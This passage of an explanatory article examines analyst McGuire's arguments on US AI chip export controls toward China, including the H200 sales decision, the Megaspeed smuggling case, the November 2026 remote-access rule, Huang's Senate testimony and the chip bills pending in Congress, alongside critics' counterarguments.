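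The idea came from the House Select Committee on China, whose recommendations McGuire endorsed in full. In February 2026, the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, and the Foreign Affairs chairman, Brian Mast, urged the administration to adopt countrywide limits on critical tools, India Weekly reported. McGuire told Mallaby that spring that he had seen no update to the equipment rules.

Huawei plans to improve its chips by stacking layers of processor, which adds transistors without requiring better lithography. Epoch AI found that export controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers, though it does not expect stacked Ascend chips before 2030.

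### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

A shortage of chips matters only if it holds back China's models, and Mallaby doubts it does. DeepSeek released an impressive model in early 2025, after more than two years of controls, and other Chinese companies followed. He estimates they are three to six months behind the Americans, and thinks a lead that short may matter less than how quickly a country puts AI to use.

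McGuire said DeepSeek had not surprised him, because in 2025 a company could still train a good model with relatively few chips. He cited private speculation that the real cost was around $500 million, which a state-backed effort could afford. He expects the controls to hurt China more each year, because the computing power used to train a leading model has grown about fourfold annually since 2018. By 2027 or 2028, he said, all the computing power in China might not be enough to train one in a reasonable time. He also pointed out that DeepSeek itself names computing power as its biggest constraint.

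He partly accepts the point about putting AI to use. He told Lindsay that if the United States is a year ahead but its military takes a year longer to adopt the technology, the result is a tie. But he thinks this makes the lead more valuable, since a country that is slower to adopt AI and has no lead would be behind.

The bigger difficulty for McGuire is that Chinese companies do not have to train their models in China. He told Mallaby that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely in American companies' data centres. When Mallaby asked whether that loophole was bigger than the controls themselves, McGuire said he thought it was, given how capable AI had become. Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American ones, a shortcut called distillation. So even if his estimates of Huawei's output are right, they do not show that China will run short of computing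 power.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes a middle position, attributing DeepSeek's success partly to flaws in the earlier controls and concluding that better ones could slow and disrupt China but not stop it. That conclusion is easier to defend than McGuire's forecast for 2027 or 2028. A gap of a few months does not show the widening lead he expects, though it doesn't prove the controls failed, either, because China might have caught up without them.

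Other critics think the controls have pushed China to become self-sufficient. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an essay from autumn 2025, cited Beijing's decision to bar its big technology companies from buying Nvidia chips as a sign of confidence in China's own chips. McGuire thought Beijing was bargaining, because it still seemed to want Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. He also argues that China had been trying to replace foreign technology for years, under five-year plans and the Made in China 2025 programme. In his view it has succeeded in many industries but found chips much harder. He said Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip in 2019, but made no more AI chips until 2024 after losing access to TSMC.

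Beijing's ambitions predate the controls, but the controls could still have strengthened them. Epoch AI describes how this could happen. As Chinese developers move to Huawei's chips, they find faults in its software, and Huawei can use what they learn to improve the next generation. So far this has not been enough. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with help from Huawei's engineers, failed to complete a run and went back to Nvidia. China is catching up faster in memory, the part Huawei most lacks. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's usable memory supply to be 73 times what Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, but 11 times in 2028.

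## What part has he played in the chip export disputes of 2026?

McGuire's forecast of a growing chip shortage in China depended on China being unable to buy the chips it could not make. In December 2025 President Trump decided to let China buy some of them, and McGuire has since become one of the most frequently quoted critics of American chip policy. He makes his criticisms in articles for the Council on Foreign Relations, interviews and quick posts on X. When a scandal over suspected chip smuggling broke in November 2026, the Council listed 14 items from outside media that had featured him over eight days.

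### The H200 decision

Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so by McGuire's forecast Huawei would not have a chip to match it until late 2027. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

BIS set the conditions in January 2026. It would judge each licence application separately, and exporters had to certify that American customers would still have enough chips. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and a company's sales of a chip to China could not exceed half its American sales.

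The administration and Nvidia argued that Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips remain dependent on American technology, and that a ban would leave Huawei with the whole market and the money to improve its products. Trump also said the sales would support American jobs.

McGuire replied in a Council article whose title called the policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable". Lawfare quotes him as writing that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". He thought the safeguards would not keep the chips from China's military or stop its AI industry from catching up, and that the only sensible policy was to sell China no AI chips.

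The first detailed figures came out ten months later, on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast released licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), exporters had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some other buyers only after BIS had approved their licences.

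If most of the approved chips are H200s, delivering them would give China about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from all the chips Huawei makes in 2026.

But the approved chips may not have arrived. U.S. records mark the approvals, which ran from December 2025 to May 2026, as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Beijing may be part of the reason. Daniel Castro's *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026) points out that Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H200 in January 2026, despite strong interest. If Beijing keeps purchases low, the sales will strengthen Chinese AI less than McGuire fears, but they also won't keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia.

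### Why he distrusts lists of companies

China also gets American chips without a licence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter rules, cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, worth $5 to 7 billion. A Justice Department indictment covers more than $2.5 billion in diverted Nvidia servers, according to FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026). The numbers are uncertain, but BIS has approved about six times as many chips as the 2024 estimate.

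In September 2025 BIS tried to close a gap in the Entity List with a rule that extended its restrictions to any foreign subsidiary at least half owned by listed companies. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and weapons. The United States then suspended the rule for a year from November 2025 as part of a trade truce.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have missed a company whose owners were not listed. This is why McGuire prefers country-wide controls on a technology, which work even if officials don't know who really owns the buyer. Their disadvantage is that honest buyers need licences too.

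### How chips reached Megaspeed

In November 2026 the argument shifted to Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore that had reportedly bought about $4.8 billion of Nvidia hardware. US authorities suspected it of helping Chinese customers get around the controls. American intelligence officials also suspected a former Megaspeed executive of gathering information about Nvidia for China. Beijing denies this, and Croucher (2026) calls the suspicion unproven in *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 and returned later that month.

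The Department of Justice (2026) gave a narrower account of the case in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on November 17. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officers inspected its premises. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but by late November there were no reports of charges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired a US law firm to review its chip inventory.

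The reason the case moved between departments is disputed. *The New York Times* reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. Commerce officials said their superiors had not told anyone to share information or interfere, according to the Taiwanese news report *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

McGuire gave his own account on December 5 in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). In October 2023, BIS blocked AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, according to McGuire, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by the former executive to a new company in Singapore, and four days after that Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. He took these dates from *The New York Times*.

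Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and it ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. But Alibaba promised to be its main customer, financiers provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed spent the money on AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

McGuire thinks that after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. He names Aivres, which had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, as a possible source. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because US export controls do not stop sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

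He treats it as settled that Megaspeed was a Chinese shell company, but no court or agency has established this. His account also combines sending restricted chips to China without a licence, which was illegal, with renting the same chips in a data centre abroad, which a Chinese company could legally do until November 2026. If Alibaba only rented computing power from a genuinely Singaporean company, it may not have broken any rules.

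In a 2024 inspection in Malaysia, Commerce Department officials reportedly found Nvidia hardware still in its boxes. Castro notes that this raised concerns that the equipment was on its way to China. The find is the best public evidence of such diversion, but it doesn't prove that any of the equipment reached China.

### The November 16 rule

On November 16, BIS filed a rule on remote access, the rental loophole that McGuire had discussed with Mallaby. It made three main changes, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains:

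- AI chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies.
- Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except in certain sales to companies with American headquarters.
- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.

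The last change concerns the route Huawei once used to get its processors from TSMC. McGuire said it restored Biden-era restrictions that the government had not fully enforced. He called the whole rule "a positive step" and said it prohibited China from renting large quantities of chips that it could not buy. In fact the rule requires a licence, so its effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and what BIS counts as significant.

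Nothing public shows that McGuire influenced the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is unusually frank about who did, describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. McGuire had worked at the council but left in 2024. Croucher reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, leads the camp in the administration that wants to cut China off from advanced American technology, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, leads the rival camp. The release's wording suggests that Commerce did not want the rule to look like its idea.

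### "ZERO effect"

A week later Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba said it had never diverted restricted chips. The listing cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place. *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) reported that the listing barred Megaspeed from buying American-made semiconductors.

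McGuire pointed out that Commerce had not applied the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, so in his view the listing did not stop anyone from shipping the company Nvidia chips from Taiwan. He wrote on X that the listing "has ZERO effect!", according to Raw Story's *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown* (2026). He said Commerce had applied the rule to every other Chinese company it had listed over access to AI chips. He said that either someone had made a drafting error, which showed how "incompetent" Commerce was at running export controls, or someone had weakened the listing on purpose, though he did not know why anyone would.

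"Zero" is probably too strong. The listing covers everything subject to US export regulations, including any goods that leave the United States. McGuire names an American company as one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, and if Aivres ships its servers from the United States, the listing affects them. But he had found a gap in what looked like a complete ban.

He also acknowledged that the November 16 rule already required a licence to send chips to Malaysia. The omission therefore mattered less than his post suggested, but this supports his larger argument, because the country-wide rule covered Megaspeed's Malaysian operations without naming them. "We should be imposing country-wide license requirements," he wrote, "not playing whack-a-mole with Entity Listings."

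### Huang's testimony

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smugglers. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* reported that he had told reporters in spring 2025 there was "no evidence" of this. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list that June.

McGuire most wanted to learn from the hearing how many chips went to Megaspeed. He wrote on December 5 that senators had repeatedly asked and that Huang "could not, or would not" tell them. Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not be responsible for whom his customers sold to.

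McGuire left it to investigators to decide what Nvidia knew. He thought the hearings had already shown "a massive compliance failure" and the danger of leaving enforcement to private companies. He wanted investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips had gone to which data centres, in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. Without that information, nobody can tell whether Megaspeed was a major or minor source of computing power for China.

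### The bills in Congress

McGuire expected Congress to pass three measures by the end of 2026. He described the contents of the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act most clearly. The third is probably the Chip Security Act. Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that senators planned to add all three bills to the annual defence bill.

| Bill | What it would do |
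|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Keep the restrictions on selling Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and let Congress block some chip sales |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including a ban on sending China ASML's immersion lithography machines |
| Chip Security Act | Require chipmakers to build in ways of verifying where a chip is |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee had earlier approved the first and third bills, according to crypto.news' *Congress advances AI chip export bills*. The committee's version of the Overwatch Act would also have cancelled existing licences until the administration explained how the chips would not help China's military or intelligence services. None of the three bills had become law when McGuire wrote.

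The Blackwell provision would only preserve an existing limit, while he wants to end all AI chip sales to China. The MATCH Act is closer to his 2025 testimony. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* explains that the bill would first give allies a chance to adopt matching controls, then use the foreign direct product rule if they did not. The resemblance does not show that he shaped the bill, since the House Select Committee on China had proposed countrywide limits on equipment before he testified.

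### The case for narrower enforcement

Castro works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy research group in Washington. He accepts that the United States should keep advanced chips from China's military, but he would do it by targeting specific violators. He fears that sweeping new restrictions would further weaken American chip companies, which the affair has already hurt. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Nvidia Scandal Spotlights China's Evasion of U.S. Chip Export Controls* (2026), podcast host Rebecca Patterson put Nvidia's market value at about $3.8 trillion in mid-November, down from $5.7 trillion in October.

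Castro also argues that Congress could end up helping Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2025, Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips. Castro worries that the Overwatch Act would make even lawful sales depend on politics. He has similar doubts about the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services. He agrees that it addresses a real loophole but thinks a broad version would burden legitimate cloud companies.

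His evidence on China is mixed, as he partly recognises. Beijing is steering buyers toward domestic chips even though Washington has offered the H200, so selling more may not change its plans. Chinese AI companies still want Nvidia's best processors badly enough to look for them in overseas data centres, which suggests that the controls hamper them. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) goes further than Castro, arguing that laws like the MATCH Act strengthen China's commitment to building its own chip industry. McGuire usually answers that China had this commitment before the controls.

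Megaspeed is a hard case for targeted enforcement. Investigators can prosecute a company only if it breaks a rule, and if McGuire is right, sellers could send Megaspeed billions of dollars of chips without a licence because Megaspeed's paperwork met the requirements. Commerce became suspicious in 2024 but did not list the company until late 2026. Enforcement has had successes elsewhere, with 17 defendants charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under Trump, according to the joint statement.

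McGuire's alternative would put more strain on BIS by requiring licences for five more countries. Witnesses at his 2025 hearing described the bureau as short of staff, and he now calls its parent department incompetent. The exception for American-owned buyers would reduce the extra work, and he has asked Congress to give the bureau more money and people. Without them, an agency he does not trust would have to make many more difficult decisions.

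### Are security officials using the affair?

Tobita Chow, a progressive analyst of US-China relations, objects to the whole campaign. In *Nvidia’s China Contradiction Versus the National-Security Oligarchy*, Chow (2026) argues that security leaders in both parties saw the midterm elections as a chance to regain influence over a weakened Trump. In his view, they are using the affair to punish Huang for lobbying against the controls and to push the administration into a harder line on China. He thinks their larger aim is to ally the technology industry with the national security establishment, and that Huang has resisted this because Nvidia could make large profits in China.

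Chow does not name McGuire or offer direct evidence of a coordinated effort, and parts of the timeline weaken Chow's argument. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and McGuire supported chip controls long before the scandal. But officials acted quickly once it broke. BIS published its remote access rule four days after Huang resigned, and said the Treasury and the NSC had written it. Chow may well be right that the scandal gave supporters of tighter controls an opportunity, even though they already held those views and the loopholes were real.

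He argues more convincingly that tighter controls risk escalation. China's leaders regard the chip controls as an attack on their country's right to develop, which one official statement listed with Taiwan among a few red lines. Beijing has answered with export controls of its own, partly modelled on the American ones, including controls on rare earths that American arms manufacturers need. Washington suspended its subsidiaries rule within six weeks, which shows how effective such retaliation can be. McGuire's proposals would close more loopholes than that rule did, and China could respond in the same way.

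McGuire came closest to publicly answering the charge of opportunism on November 24, when he said on MS NOW that the problem was Nvidia selling billions of dollars in chips to Chinese shell companies, not Huang's private life.
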